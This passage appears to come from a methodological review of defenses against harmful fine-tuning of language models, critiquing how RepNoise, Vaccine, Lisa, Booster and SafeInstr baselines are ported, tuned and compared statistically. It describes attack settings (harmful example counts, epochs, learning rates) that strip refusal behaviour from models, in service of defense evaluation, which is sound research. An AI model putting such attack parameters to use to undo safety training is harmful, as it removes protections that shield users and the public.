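Some of the differences in the table are unlikely to be the cause. The original defense was trained on the same examples the attacker used, but it did about as well in the original paper's tests with unseen examples from the same dataset. The Booster attack used far fewer harmful examples, which should, if anything, have made it easier to defend against.

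The attack's length is a more plausible explanation. The original attacks ran for 125 or 1,250 updates at a batch size of 8, while the attack in the Booster pipeline ran for 2,000. Rosati and colleagues found that a second epoch could defeat RepNoise, but only with 10,000 examples and a learning rate of at least 8 × 10⁻⁵. They also ran an attack with 100 harmful BeaverTails examples for 25 epochs at a starting rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is close to the Booster attack in harmful data and repetition. RepNoise scored 0.06 there, so repeating 100 harmful examples does not by itself defeat it. However, that attack used a batch size of 64 and so had only about 50 updates.

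The benign data may also have helped the attack. In the Booster pipeline, nine tenths of the user's examples come from an ordinary task. RepNoise's developers ran a related test, training their defended model on harmless datasets before attacking it. With one of these, a collection of news texts called CACAPO, the attack raised the harmfulness score to 0.27, compared with 0.08 without the extra training. RepNoise still did much better than the undefended model, which reached 0.67, so this effect alone seems too small to explain the ported result.

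The change in starting model is harder to assess. RepNoise was designed to make existing refusal behavior difficult to remove, and it was originally tested on models that already had this behavior. In the Booster pipeline, the same training run has to teach the model to refuse while also damaging its representation of harmful text. No experiment in either paper isolates the effect of this change.

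LoRA could matter because RepNoise depends on changes deep in the network. When Rosati and colleagues froze the first ten layers during defense training, the protection disappeared, with scores of 0.72 and 0.73. LoRA also restricts how the weights can change, though it doesn't freeze whole layers. The learning rates in the table are also hard to compare, because adapters usually need higher rates than full fine-tuning.

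The most specific doubt is whether the reimplementation kept the data paired. The mask works only if a harmful example and its safe partner contain the same question. In the original ablation, removing only the mask let three of the six attacks succeed, with scores of 0.67 to 0.74. Huang and colleagues describe drawing 5,000 alignment examples and "another 5000 instances" of harmful data, which could mean that they drew the two sets separately and broke up the pairs. But elsewhere they call the source paired data, so they may have kept the pairs together.

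The evidence does not identify one cause, but it does show that a port of RepNoise could fail for reasons unrelated to the idea behind it. RepNoise's inventors describe the method as very sensitive to its settings, including the random seed. The Booster table shows only that this version of RepNoise, trained in this way from this starting model, gave almost no protection.

### SafeInstr: the safety examples are the method

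SafeInstr comes from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun et al., 2023), which adds examples of safe answers to the instruction-tuning data. The objective is the ordinary SFT loss on the combined data, so a reimplementation has no special loss term to get wrong. SafeInstr differs from the SFT baseline almost entirely in its choice of safety examples.

With n user examples and m safety examples, the share of safety examples in an average batch is

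m / (n + m)

Bianchi and colleagues found that a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, made a LLaMA model substantially safer, but that too many could make it refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. They were mainly concerned with models that learn to follow instructions without learning to be safe. The user data in the shared setup is a harder test because it deliberately teaches harmful answers.

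A team that reimplements this recipe faithfully still has to decide whether to keep the proportion of safety examples or their absolute number. Keeping the proportion of 3% adds about 30 safety examples to the usual 1,000 user examples, while keeping the absolute number adds several hundred. The team could reasonably call either version SafeInstr, but the usual attack contains 100 harmful examples, which would outnumber the safety examples by about three to one in the first version and be outnumbered by them in the second.

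*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) compares SafeInstr with its own defense, which repairs a fine-tuned model by merging some of its layers with those of a safer model. Djuhera and colleagues tried SafeInstr with 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 safety examples and kept the safest variant. This is generous to the baseline on safety, and readers can see the range of versions they considered.

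In the shared setup with n = 1,000, safety examples would make up 9% of the data at the low end of this range and 71% at the high end. At 20 epochs and a batch size of 10, the number of updates would rise from 2,200 to 7,000, and the customer would pay for the extra training on every job.

Hu and colleagues object that SafeInstr and Lisa need more safety data as the amount of harmful data grows, and the provider doesn't know that amount in advance. But they also increased the safety data for their own defense, from 1,000 examples in most experiments to 5,000 when all of the user's data was harmful, to get more stable results. Comparing a method that uses 5,000 safety examples with a version of SafeInstr that uses 100 would largely measure the difference in data.

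The Vaccine paper includes an early test of the same idea under the name VLGuard. This baseline comes from work on models that process images as well as text, and it also mixes safety data into the user's data. At p = 0.1 it scored 54.4, compared with 55.2 for SFT, and at p = 0.2 it scored 53.6, compared with 60.0. SafeMERGE's search is a reason to ask how much safety data the baseline had before concluding from the p = 0.1 scores alone that mixing in safety data doesn't work.

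The source of the safety examples also matters. Examples from BeaverTails would closely resemble the attack and the test in the shared setup, while examples from another collection would better show how SafeInstr handles unfamiliar requests. RepNoise, though a different kind of defense, shows how large such an effect can be. It failed against HEX-PHI questions, but the harmfulness score fell from 0.74 to 0.01 when Rosati and colleagues extended the defense with 230 other HEX-PHI questions.

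When safety training happens is also part of the method. In one baseline in the RepNoise paper, the chat model was trained on refusals to 10,000 harmful questions before the attack. This gave no protection, with scores between 0.74 and 0.76. SafeInstr uses the same kind of examples but trains on them during fine-tuning, where they can counter the effect of the user's data. A reimplementation that moved them to the alignment stage would no longer be testing SafeInstr.

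### What a port can fairly test

A good reason to run every method in one pipeline is that a provider has one service, with its own models, adapters and training settings, and wants to know which defense works there. A method that works only with the model and learning rate from its original paper is of little use to that provider. The provider can't choose a defense by comparing scores from separate experiments, because a low harmful score might be due to a weak attack or an unusually safe starting model rather than the defense.

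The argument is even stronger for RepNoise, because Rosati and colleagues assumed an attacker who could choose a LoRA adapter, a low learning rate, a mixture of benign and harmful data, and 20 epochs. These are all features of the Booster attack, so testing RepNoise against them is fair, even though the original experiments did not combine them.

However, a reimplementation often changes the defense along with the attack. Evaluators' freedom to choose the attack does not justify using a different starting model, using broken data pairs or confining the defense to a small adapter. If any of these changes caused RepNoise's poor score, the attack succeeded against a model that RepNoise's inventors would not have considered properly defended.

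Vaccine's results in the RepNoise paper show the same problem. Rosati and colleagues ran Vaccine on the chat model and attacked it with purely harmful data. In the weakest attack, Vaccine lowered the harmfulness score from 0.47 to 0.28. In the other five attacks, the harmfulness score with Vaccine was between 0.70 and 0.76, about the same as for the undefended model.

Each method looked useful in its inventors' experiments and nearly useless in the other group's. Vaccine was not designed for the attack used in the RepNoise paper. Huang and colleagues developed it for a service in which part of the user's data is harmful, and in their own experiments its lead over SFT shrank from 9.8 points at p = 0.05 to 3.4 at p = 0.2. They argue that providers could detect datasets with a high proportion of harmful examples by ordinary screening. The RepNoise paper's result should concern anyone who wants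 to release the weights of a Vaccine-trained model, but it is weak evidence against Vaccine as a defense for a fine-tuning service.

A reader can separate these cases only if the paper describes how each baseline was built as well as how it was attacked. The paper should name the code and any changes to it, write out the loss with the correct weight on each term, and state which model the defense started from. It should also give the number and source of the training examples and say whether any pairing between them was kept. Hu and colleagues write that they "basically follow" the original configurations of their baselines. That is too vague, because it could describe a RepNoise baseline that keeps the original loss weights but changes the starting model, the adapter and the training schedule.

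The RepNoise paper reimplements Security Vectors, a defense that keeps an adapter trained on harmful data switched on while the user's data trains the rest of the model. Rosati and colleagues say they left out one of its optimization procedures because the original paper did not describe it in enough detail. Their version scored 0.07 in the weakest attack and 0.66 in the strongest. Because they disclosed the omission, readers know that these scores belong to a simplified version and that the full method might have done better.

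The most informative addition would be an anchor run, in which the team first uses its code to reproduce one result from the original paper. For RepNoise, this could be the attack with 1,000 examples at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, where the expected score is 0.08. If the anchor run fails, the code or its settings are suspect, and the ported row is weak evidence about the method. If it succeeds, the team can switch the starting model, the data and the pipeline to the common setup one at a time to see which change removes the protection.

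This would require about four extra alignment runs for each baseline. Huang and colleagues report 2.69 hours for RepNoise, the slowest method in their table, so four runs of it would take roughly eleven hours of computing.

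## Who tunes the baselines

A team that copies a rival method's loss exactly still has to choose its hyperparameters, the numbers an experimenter fixes before training starts. Vaccine has one main hyperparameter, ρ, which limits the size of the disturbance. RepNoise has two weights, α and β. A bad choice can make a good method perform badly. Huang and colleagues varied the size of the simulated harmful step in Booster, which they also call α. They measured a harmful score of 8.3 at their default of 0.1 and 72.4 at 0.5, which is more than twice the score of a model with no defense. Another team that ran Booster at 0.5 would have accurately reported its result and concluded that Booster makes models less safe.

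### Tuning parity

A comparison has tuning parity when every method gets the same search budget and the experimenters pick each method's final setting by the same rule, using data separate from the test set.

Equal tuning budgets are hard to define because methods differ in how many hyperparameters they have and how long each trial takes. In the Booster pipeline, trying another value for Lisa takes one fine-tuning run of about 0.1 hours, while every new RepNoise setting requires an alignment run of 2.69 hours. Trying five values of Vaccine's ρ takes a little over five hours of alignment, while trying five values for each of RepNoise's two weights makes 25 combinations and takes about 67 hours. Five trials per method would therefore cover Vaccine's range much better than RepNoise's. Still, reporting the number of trials per method is a workable standard, and it at least lets readers see which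 methods got none.

The selection rule matters because each trial produces two scores, harmful score (HS) and fine-tune accuracy (FA), and the setting with the best HS may not have the best FA.

Choosing settings on separate data matters because a setting can score best partly by happening to suit the prompts it was scored on. If those prompts are also the test set, the published score is partly due to chance. Separate data are easy to get here, since BeaverTails has far more harmful questions than anyone tests on, and a few hundred could be set aside for choosing settings. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues describe setting any aside.

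### What the papers disclose

The table lists the settings in three papers from the shared setup, along with any search the authors report. The last row for each paper is its new method.

| Paper | Method | Final setting | Reported search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Vaccine | ρ = 5 | 0.1, 1, 2, 5, 10 |
| | Lisa | ρ = 0.01 | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 |
| | RepNoise | α = 1, β = 0.001 | none |
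| | Booster (new) | λ = 5, α = 0.1 | eight values of λ and six of α, shown as a sensitivity analysis |
| Hu and colleagues | Vaccine, Lisa, RepNoise | same as above | same as above |
| | Bayesian Data Scheduler (new) | softmax weighting, initial weight 0.1, scheduler learning rate 5 × 10⁻³ | three weighting functions, with further tests of the prior and the initial weight |
| Nguyen and colleagues | RepNoise | α = 1, β = 0.001 | none |
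| | TAR | weights of 2 (resistance) and 1 (general ability) | none |
| | Vaccine, Lisa, Booster | no values in the baseline descriptions | none |
| | BECON (new) | ρ = ε = 0.1, λ₁ = 5, λ₂ = λ₃ = 0.1, τ = 0.5 | none |

In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues searched for good hyperparameter values for Vaccine and Lisa. Neither winning value is at the edge of its grid, so a much better value just outside the range is less likely. They also invented both methods, which makes ρ = 5 the nearest thing to an inventors' recommendation for this pipeline. RepNoise, the only baseline invented by others, is also the only one without a reported search. Its two values are the ones its inventors published for a different pipeline. The compute each RepNoise trial needs may explain this, but Huang and colleagues don't give a reason. Their reproducibility statement refers readers to an appendix for how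 they selected hyperparameters, but the appendix gives only the settings, not the selection rule.

The second group of rows probably does not represent a second search. In the comparison across harmful ratios on SST2, Hu and colleagues' baseline scores are identical to those in the Booster paper, including two given to one decimal place among scores given to two. Retraining a seven-billion-parameter model would be unlikely to reproduce every digit, so they seem to have carried the old results over. Their GSM8K column also matches the one in the Booster paper, which disagrees with that paper's own appendix, and they cite the column's doubtful score of 3.7 for Vaccine as evidence that Vaccine is unstable across tasks. Carrying results over reasonably saves computing when the setup is identical, but the same results in two papers represent only one search. Hu and colleagues must have run Booster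 themselves at harmful ratios above 0.2, which the original paper does not cover.

For their own method, the same authors compared three functions for turning a learned number into the weight of a training example. With two of them, the weights of harmless examples fell along with those of harmful ones, and fine-tuning suffered. The third, softmax, compares each example's loss with a weighted average, so harmless examples can gain weight while harmful ones lose it. This ordinary method development is also a form of tuning. Researchers usually discard several worse versions of a new method before reporting its results, but they run a baseline in its published form. Counting only the grid values tried for each method therefore understates the new method's advantage.

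BECON gained the same advantage in another way. One of its loss terms is a weighted version of Booster's penalty and uses Booster's default strength of 5 and step size of 0.1. Whether or not Nguyen and colleagues ran a search, they started with values that already worked in almost the same pipeline. When they applied BECON to making a model forget hazardous biological knowledge, they lowered the strength to 1 and the step size to 0.01. Other teams kept RepNoise's α = 1 and β = 0.001 when they moved it into the shared setup.

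Something similar happened to Vaccine in the RepNoise paper, where Rosati and colleagues ran it at ρ = 1. Vaccine's inventors later included that value in the Booster grid but chose 5 instead. The best ρ may well be different for a chat model under a purely harmful attack, so this doesn't prove that the baseline was badly tuned. But Vaccine's poor result in the RepNoise paper has the same weakness as RepNoise's poor result in the Booster paper.

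### How picking the best setting flatters a method

A search improves a reported score in two ways. It finds settings that really are better, and it finds settings that got lucky. The second effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose k settings are equally good, with a true harmful score μ, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. If the team reports the lowest score, its expected value is

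E[lowest score] = μ − c_k · s

where c_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for k = 1, 0.56 for k = 2, 1.03 for k = 4, 1.16 for k = 5 and 1.42 for k = 8. So a search over four equally good values, as many as the Lisa grid has, would improve the score by about one standard deviation without improving the defense at all.

What this is worth in points depends on s. Nguyen and colleagues trained BECON and RepNoise three times each, changing only the random seed, and attacked both with purely harmful data for 20 epochs. The standard deviation was 1.66 points for BECON and 14.84 for RepNoise. These are rough estimates from three runs, but they serve as a case of small noise and a case of large noise:

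| | Small noise (s = 1.66) | Large noise (s = 14.84) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain, best of 4 | 1.7 points | 15.3 points |
| Expected gain, best of 5 | 1.9 points | 17.2 points |

If the noise is small, selection could reorder only methods with similar scores, and it could not produce Booster's 20-point lead over Vaccine in the column for p = 0.1. If the noise is large, selection could produce almost any ranking. In the same experiment, the average harmful score was 25.6 for BECON and 32.3 for RepNoise. If each method had five equally good settings with these averages and standard deviations, and a team reported the best of the five, the expected scores would be about 23.6 for BECON and 15.1 for RepNoise. RepNoise, the worse and less stable method, would come out well ahead even though both methods had the same budget and selection rule.

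Searching equally for every method is therefore not enough by itself. The team also needs to retrain the winning setting with a new seed, score it on the held-out test prompts and report that score instead of the one that won. On average, this removes the part of the winning score that came from luck, and it takes one more run per method. Averaging over three seeds before choosing a setting also helps, because it divides s, and therefore the gain, by √3.

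The Booster table allows a rough estimate of this effect for Vaccine, whose reported score is from the best of five settings, while the SFT baseline had nothing to search. The apparent repeat runs in that paper imply a standard deviation of about 1.3 for SFT and 3.0 for Booster. If Vaccine's noise lies in this range, selection could account for 1.6 to 3.5 points of its 5.4-point lead over SFT. This is close to an upper limit, because the five values of ρ were probably not equally good, and one that was far better than the others would have won without luck. The five settings were also presumably scored on the same prompts, so they share part of the measurement error, and shared error does not help one setting beat another.

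Huang and colleagues do not seem to have chosen Booster's defaults simply by picking the best result. In their sensitivity analysis, λ = 20 has a lower harmful score than the default λ = 5 (5.2 against 8.3) and slightly higher accuracy (93.46% against 93.23%). The smaller step α = 0.01 also has a lower harmful score, 4.7. But these differences are smaller than the 4.3-point gap between what appear to be two runs of the default, so they don't show that the defaults were poor.

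### Settings chosen for another experiment

The opposite error is to give a baseline too little tuning. A team runs it once with the values from the original paper, which were chosen for another model, task or training schedule. This is easy to defend to a reviewer, but it can hurt a baseline's result much more than lucky selection can improve it. Picking the best of five adds about two points when noise is small, while moving Booster's α from 0.1 to 0.5 made its result 64 points worse. Booster is less sensitive to λ, but its harmful score still rose sharply, from 5.2 at λ = 20 to 23.4 at 50 and 77.2 at 100.

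RepNoise's loss weights may not transfer to the Booster pipeline, because the right weights depend on the size of the loss terms they balance, and the size of the harmful loss depends on the starting model. Huang and colleagues measured a harmful loss of 1.58 in the raw Llama-2-7B model and 3.92 after ordinary safety training, since a model trained to refuse assigns harmful answers a lower probability. RepNoise's inventors set their weights for a model that already refused. The Booster pipeline starts from a raw model, where the harmful loss is probably much lower, and trains for much longer. The same β = 0.001 may be too weak there, or too strong by the end of the longer training. Only a hyperparameter search would show which, and neither of the two groups that ran RepNoise in this setup reports one.

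Vaccine's results in the BECON paper raise the same suspicion. On SST2 with Llama-2-7B and p = 0.2, Nguyen and colleagues report a harmful score of 44.2 for Vaccine and 36.3 for SFT, so the defense did worse than plain fine-tuning. Without the value of ρ, a reader can't tell whether Vaccine fails under the repaired data splits or whether a value that suited one pipeline worsens results in another.

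Nguyen and colleagues also use this argument when their own method, BECON, falls behind. On GSM8K, Booster has a higher fine-tune accuracy than BECON on all three main models, and on Qwen2-7B it also has a slightly lower harmful score (2.19 against 2.48). They conjecture that the gap comes mainly from using one default configuration for every task, which may not be the best for mathematics, and point out in support that BECON wins on both metrics with two newer models. The conjecture is plausible, but it is equally plausible for Vaccine, Lisa and RepNoise, and nobody offers it for those methods, which lost far more often in these tables.

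### Selecting on safety or on accuracy

Most defenses trade some accuracy for safety, and their hyperparameters control how much, so the choice of setting depends on what the team wants to optimize. In Booster's λ sweep, λ = 50 and λ = 100 tie for the highest accuracy, 93.58%. A team that selected on accuracy alone could have chosen λ = 100 and ended up with a model that answers 77% of harmful prompts. A team that selected on the harmful score alone would choose α = 0.01 over α = 0.1 and lose 0.45 points of accuracy, or four of the 872 test sentences. That loss is negligible on SST2 because nearly every method scores between 92% and 94%.

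GSM8K is different. The table gives averages over four harmful ratios from 0.05 to 0.2, from the appendix of Huang and colleagues.

| Method | HS (lower is better) | FA (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 27.60 | 15.55 |
| RepNoise | 26.60 | 14.78 |
| Vaccine | 14.50 | 13.43 |
| Lisa | 10.38 | 12.00 |
| Booster | 11.48 | 18.05 |

Lisa has the lowest harmful score, but if a defense may lower accuracy by at most one point relative to SFT, Lisa and Vaccine are ruled out and Booster wins easily. Huang and colleagues favor Booster because it gives up 1.1 points of safety for 6.05 points of accuracy, which is a fair argument for this set of experiments. They repeat the argument for the experiments that vary the sample number, where they call Lisa's lead in safety slight, at 1.9 points. But the averages in their table are 8.33 for Lisa and 17.43 for Booster, a difference of 9.1, so the digits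 may have been transposed. With 2,000 examples, Lisa scores 9.8 and Booster 38.5, and many providers would accept a five-point drop in arithmetic to avoid the higher harmful score.

Even so, the Lisa row depends on ρ = 0.01, which sets the strength of the penalty that keeps the weights from moving. A weaker penalty should let the model learn more of both the customer's task and the attacker's. Huang and colleagues tried four values but report scores only for this one, and they don't say which task or metric they used to choose it. If they chose it on SST2, where a strong penalty barely lowers accuracy, the penalty would be too strong for GSM8K, and Lisa would look safe but poor at mathematics. The table shows roughly that pattern, but it would also appear if Lisa were bad at mathematics at every ρ.

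Vaccine may have the same problem. Gemma2-9B aligned with Vaccine solved 9.5% of GSM8K problems before fine-tuning on any user data, compared with 13.8% for SFT and 13.4% for Booster. A larger ρ plausibly reduces general ability more, so a search based only on harmful scores could have selected a value that a provider would reject.

Reporting all the trials would remove most of this uncertainty. With the harmful score and accuracy for each of Lisa's four values, readers could compare methods at equal accuracy or equal safety without depending on the authors' preference between the two. Where space allows only one row, the authors can state in a sentence how they chose it. Djuhera and colleagues, for example, stated that they kept the safest of four SafeInstr variants.

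### One set of hyperparameters for every task

Huang and colleagues anticipate part of the objection. They concede that Booster depends on λ and α and that the best values differ between tasks. But they argue that a provider could not tune these values for each task, because it aligns the model once, before it knows what any customer will train it for. They therefore used the same Booster settings for all four tasks to keep the evaluation fair.

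Under this rule, Booster was not tuned separately for each column of the table, so its scores on AGNEWS, GSM8K and AlpacaEval are not each the best of several attempts. The results fit this account. Booster has by far the lowest harmful score on SST2 and AGNEWS, but it does much worse than Lisa on AlpacaEval, and a team that tuned for each task would probably have tried to close that gap. The rule is also realistic, since a provider using an alignment-stage defense is in the same position.

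This argument doesn't explain how the team chose the single set of values for λ and α. If the team developed Booster on SST2, its default task, then that choice could have improved the SST2 scores, which are behind the paper's headline figures. AGNEWS would be a better guide to new tasks than SST2, although both are short classification problems. The argument also covers only Booster's own settings, and fixing λ and α doesn't affect a RepNoise baseline whose weights come from another pipeline.

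The rule may even be unfair to Lisa. Lisa works during the customer's fine-tuning, when the provider already has the customer's data. The provider could hold back some of those examples to measure accuracy, use its own harmful prompts to measure safety, and choose ρ for each job. At 0.1 hours per run, trying all four values would take less than half an hour. The provider would have to repeat this search for every customer, which is a real disadvantage of fine-tuning-stage defenses, but the comparison can account for it by including the added time. Restricting Lisa to one ρ for every task removes an option that providers have in practice with Lisa but not with Vaccine, RepNoise or Booster.

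## How precise a harmful score is

Even for a single trained model, the harmful score depends partly on which prompts the experimenters drew. If Huang and colleagues had drawn a different 1,000 BeaverTails prompts, the scores in the Booster table would be slightly different. This variation is test-set error, and anyone can estimate it from the score and the number of prompts.

### The error of a percentage

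Let q be the true rate, the share of harmful answers the model would give over all prompts of the kind in the test set. Count each answer as 1 if the classifier marks it as harmful and 0 otherwise. A single answer then has mean q and variance

q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q)

The average of m independent answers has this variance divided by m. Its standard deviation, the standard error, is

SE = √(q(1 − q) / m)

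The true rate q is unknown, so the measured score replaces it in the calculation. For Vaccine, a score of 0.283 on m = 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of 0.0142, or 1.4 percentage points. The score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate in about 95% of samples, so Vaccine's margin of error is ±2.8 points. Halving that margin requires four times as many prompts.

The difference between two methods' scores has a larger margin of error than either score alone, because both scores are uncertain. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. The table applies this formula to the SST2 column at p = 0.1.

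| Comparison | Gap in HS | 95% margin | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (33.7) and RepNoise (32.1) | 1.6 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| RepNoise (32.1) and Vaccine (28.3) | 3.8 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| SFT (33.7) and Vaccine (28.3) | 5.4 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Vaccine (28.3) and Lisa (23.7) | 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Lisa (23.7) and Booster (8.3) | 15.4 | 3.1 | 9.6 |
| Vaccine (28.3) and Booster (8.3) | 20.0 | 3.3 | 12.0 |

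Booster's lead over Vaccine is twelve standard errors, so the choice of prompts can't explain it. The order of Vaccine and RepNoise is not established, because the gap between them is slightly smaller than its margin of error. RepNoise's lead over no defense is well within its margin of error.

Five methods make ten pairs, and when all ten are compared at the 95% level, at least one false difference is fairly likely. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error rate by ten, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 2.8 standard errors. Booster still beats every other method, and Lisa still beats SFT and RepNoise, but Vaccine's lead over SFT and Lisa's lead over Vaccine fall below the new threshold.

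The other columns show that Vaccine clearly did better than RepNoise under the mildest attack. At p = 0.05, Vaccine scored 12.1 and RepNoise 20.7, a gap of about five standard errors. This advantage disappeared as the share of harmful data grew. At p = 0.2, the scores were 55.2 and 55.5, a difference of three answers in 1,000.

Smaller test sets have wider margins of error. The original Vaccine experiment used 500 prompts, which gives a margin of 6.2 points. Vaccine's 7.0-point lead over SFT at p = 0.1 barely exceeds that margin, and its 3.4-point lead at p = 0.2 is well below it. In the BECON paper, which used 699 prompts, Vaccine had a harmful score of 44.2, compared with 36.3 for SFT. Vaccine's score is worse by three standard errors, so chance in the selection of prompts is unlikely to explain the difference.

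These margins assume that the answers are independent. But some questions appear several times in BeaverTails, and a model will probably treat two copies of a question alike. If every test question appeared twice and both copies always got the same verdict, 1,000 prompts would give only as much information as 500, and the margins would be 41% wider. *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for comparing evaluation results, warns that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated sampling of the same item.

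### Comparing methods on the same prompts

Another flaw usually makes the margins for differences too wide. In the Booster experiments, every method answers the same test prompts, some of which are harder to refuse than others. If a sample happens to contain many hard prompts, all the scores rise together, and the gap between two methods changes much less than either score.

A paired test uses only the prompts on which two methods differ. The Booster paper includes such a prompt, about hiding a body from a search dog. The classifier marked the answers from SFT, Lisa, RepNoise and Vaccine as harmful and Booster's as harmless. That prompt is evidence for Booster over Vaccine, but it doesn't help compare Vaccine with RepNoise, because the classifier marked both answers as harmful.

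For yes-or-no outcomes the usual paired test is McNemar's. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the first method gives a harmful answer, and c the number on which only the second does. If the methods are equally safe, each of these b + c prompts is as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. When b + c is small, the exact coin-toss probabilities should replace this approximation.

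The counts inside the next table are invented. Only the totals match the published scores.

| Invented example | Vaccine harmful | Vaccine safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise harmful | 240 | 81 | 321 |
| RepNoise safe | 43 | 636 | 679 |
| Total | 283 | 717 | 1,000 |

Here b = 81 and c = 43, so z = 38 / √124 = 3.4. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times. If the two methods had failed together on only 100 prompts instead of 240, the published scores would be the same, but b would be 221, c would be 183 and z would be 1.9, which is not significant.

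The paired test is significant if the two methods share at least 115 harmful answers. If their failures were unrelated, they would share about 91. Both models start from the same weights and train on the same attack data, so they seem likely to share many more than that, and the test could well confirm Vaccine's lead for these two trained models. But readers can't run it without the counts.

A paper could make the test possible by releasing one file per method that lists each prompt, the model's answer and the classifier's label. The whole SST2 column at p = 0.1 would take 5,000 rows. Printing b and c for each important comparison would be enough for McNemar's test, but the full answers would also let readers apply a different classifier. Huang and colleagues mention no per-prompt outputs in the README of their Vaccine repository. Anyone who wanted the pairs would have to retrain the models,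 and the retrained models would differ from the published ones.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model evaluation, recommends reporting pairwise differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores. From the correlation r, a reader can recover the paired standard error:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂)

In the invented table r is 0.71, which shrinks the margin from 4.0 points to 2.2. The gain can be larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Wang (2025) found paired analysis can be several times more powerful than unpaired analysis. None of this needs new mathematics, and *evalci* describes every routine in its library as decades old.

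### The precision of fine-tune accuracy

The same formula applies to fine-tune accuracy. On the 872 SST2 sentences, an accuracy of 93% has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Vaccine's 93.69% and Booster's 93.23% differ by 0.46 points, or four sentences, which is less than the 2.3-point margin for independent samples.

Even a paired test could not make this difference significant. The most favorable case for Vaccine is that it got those four sentences right, Booster got them wrong, and the two methods agreed on all the others. McNemar's test would then give p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, the probability that four coin tosses all land on the same side. If every disagreement favors the same method, there must be at least six for p to fall below 0.05. On this test set, therefore, no accuracy gap smaller than six sentences (0.69 points) can be significant by McNemar's test.

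GSM8K has 1,000 test problems, and the differences between methods are larger. In the Booster paper's appendix, at p = 0.1, Booster scores 18.1% and Vaccine 13.6%, a difference of 4.5 points with a margin of error of 3.2. Booster's lead over SFT (16.1%) is 2.0 points with a margin of error of 3.3, so the evidence that Booster improves on plain fine-tuning at mathematics is weaker than the evidence that it does less damage than Vaccine.

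AlpacaEval has by far the least precise accuracy scores. Huang and colleagues state that they used 122 items, which gives a standard error of about 4.5 points at an accuracy of 45%. The margin for a difference between two independent scores would be about 12 points. The five methods range from 41.35% for Lisa to 45.67% for SFT, a spread smaller than one standard error of a single score, so the AlpacaEval accuracies are too imprecise to rank the methods.

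The printed values also don't fit 122 items. The experimenters had ChatGPT judge the helpfulness of each answer, and such judgments can end in ties. If a tie counts as half a win, every possible score is a multiple of 1/244, and none of the five printed values is such a multiple to two decimal places. With 104 items the possible scores are multiples of 1/208, and all five fit:

| Method | Printed accuracy | Wins out of 104, ties as half |
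|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45.67 | 47.5 |
| Booster | 45.19 | 47 |
| Vaccine | 44.71 | 46.5 |
| RepNoise | 41.83 | 43.5 |
| Lisa | 41.35 | 43 |

No other number of items up to 122 fits all five under this rule. This arithmetic uses only the printed values and doesn't explain why the count would be 104. The Vaccine repository's README doesn't explain it either, since it covers data preparation for SST2, GSM8K and AGNEWS but not AlpacaEval. The public version of AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, and Huang and colleagues use 700 for training, which would leave 105. One failed judgment would reduce that to 104, but this is a guess. With 104 items the standard error would be about 4.9 points instead of 4.5, which doesn't change the ranking.

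### A comparison on ten prompts

Vaccine works on the embeddings and Booster on the weights, so a provider might combine them. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues tested VaccineBooster, which does both in every training step, in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026). It computes the gradient on safe answers with Vaccine's disturbance in place and adds Booster's correction. They aligned Llama-2-7B on 5,000 safe examples from BeaverTails and then attacked it with 500 examples, all harmful.

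They measured the result on ten harmful prompts, with one training run per configuration and no fixed random seed. Besides counting refusals, they used OpenAI's moderation service to score each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is safer.

| Method | Refusals before the attack | Refusals after the attack | Mean moderation score after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaccineBooster | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.315 |
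| Vaccine only | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.411 |
| Booster only | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.401 |

Akram and colleagues see a possible trade-off in the table, in which the combination produces safer content and Booster alone preserves more refusals. Their calculations also show that the evidence is weak. With five refusals out of ten, the 95% interval for the true refusal rate is 24% to 76%. The largest difference between two defenses, five refusals against two, has a p-value of 0.35 by Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of answers as independent.

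McNemar's test would suit the data better because all methods were tested on the same prompts, but it can't change the conclusion that none of the differences in refusals between the three defenses is statistically significant. In the case most favorable to finding a difference, Booster refused the two prompts that VaccineBooster refused and three more, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.25.

The moderation scores are averages of continuous values, so the formula for percentages doesn't apply. Their standard error depends on how much the scores vary from prompt to prompt, which the paper doesn't report. In an unpaired comparison, the largest gap, 0.096, would exceed its margin of error only if the standard deviation across prompts were below about 0.11. That is unlikely for a method when the moderation service flagged four of its ten answers.

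The attack's effect is still statistically significant for two of the defenses. Every model refused all ten prompts before the attack, so any change could only be a lost refusal. VaccineBooster lost eight refusals (exact p = 0.008) and Vaccine lost seven (p = 0.016). Booster lost five, which is just short of significance (p = 0.06).

Akram and colleagues estimate that it would take roughly forty prompts per method to confirm a difference as large as 50% versus 20%, and several hundred to confirm 50% versus 40%. They correctly call the trade-off an observed pattern rather than an established effect.

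Huang and colleagues had already tried a combination of the two methods in the Booster paper, with 500 alignment examples. They varied the sample number n at p = 0.1:

| n | Booster | Vaccine+Booster | Gap | 95% margin if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12.2 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 26.6 | 23.8 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 1,500 | 47.5 | 44.4 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 2,000 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
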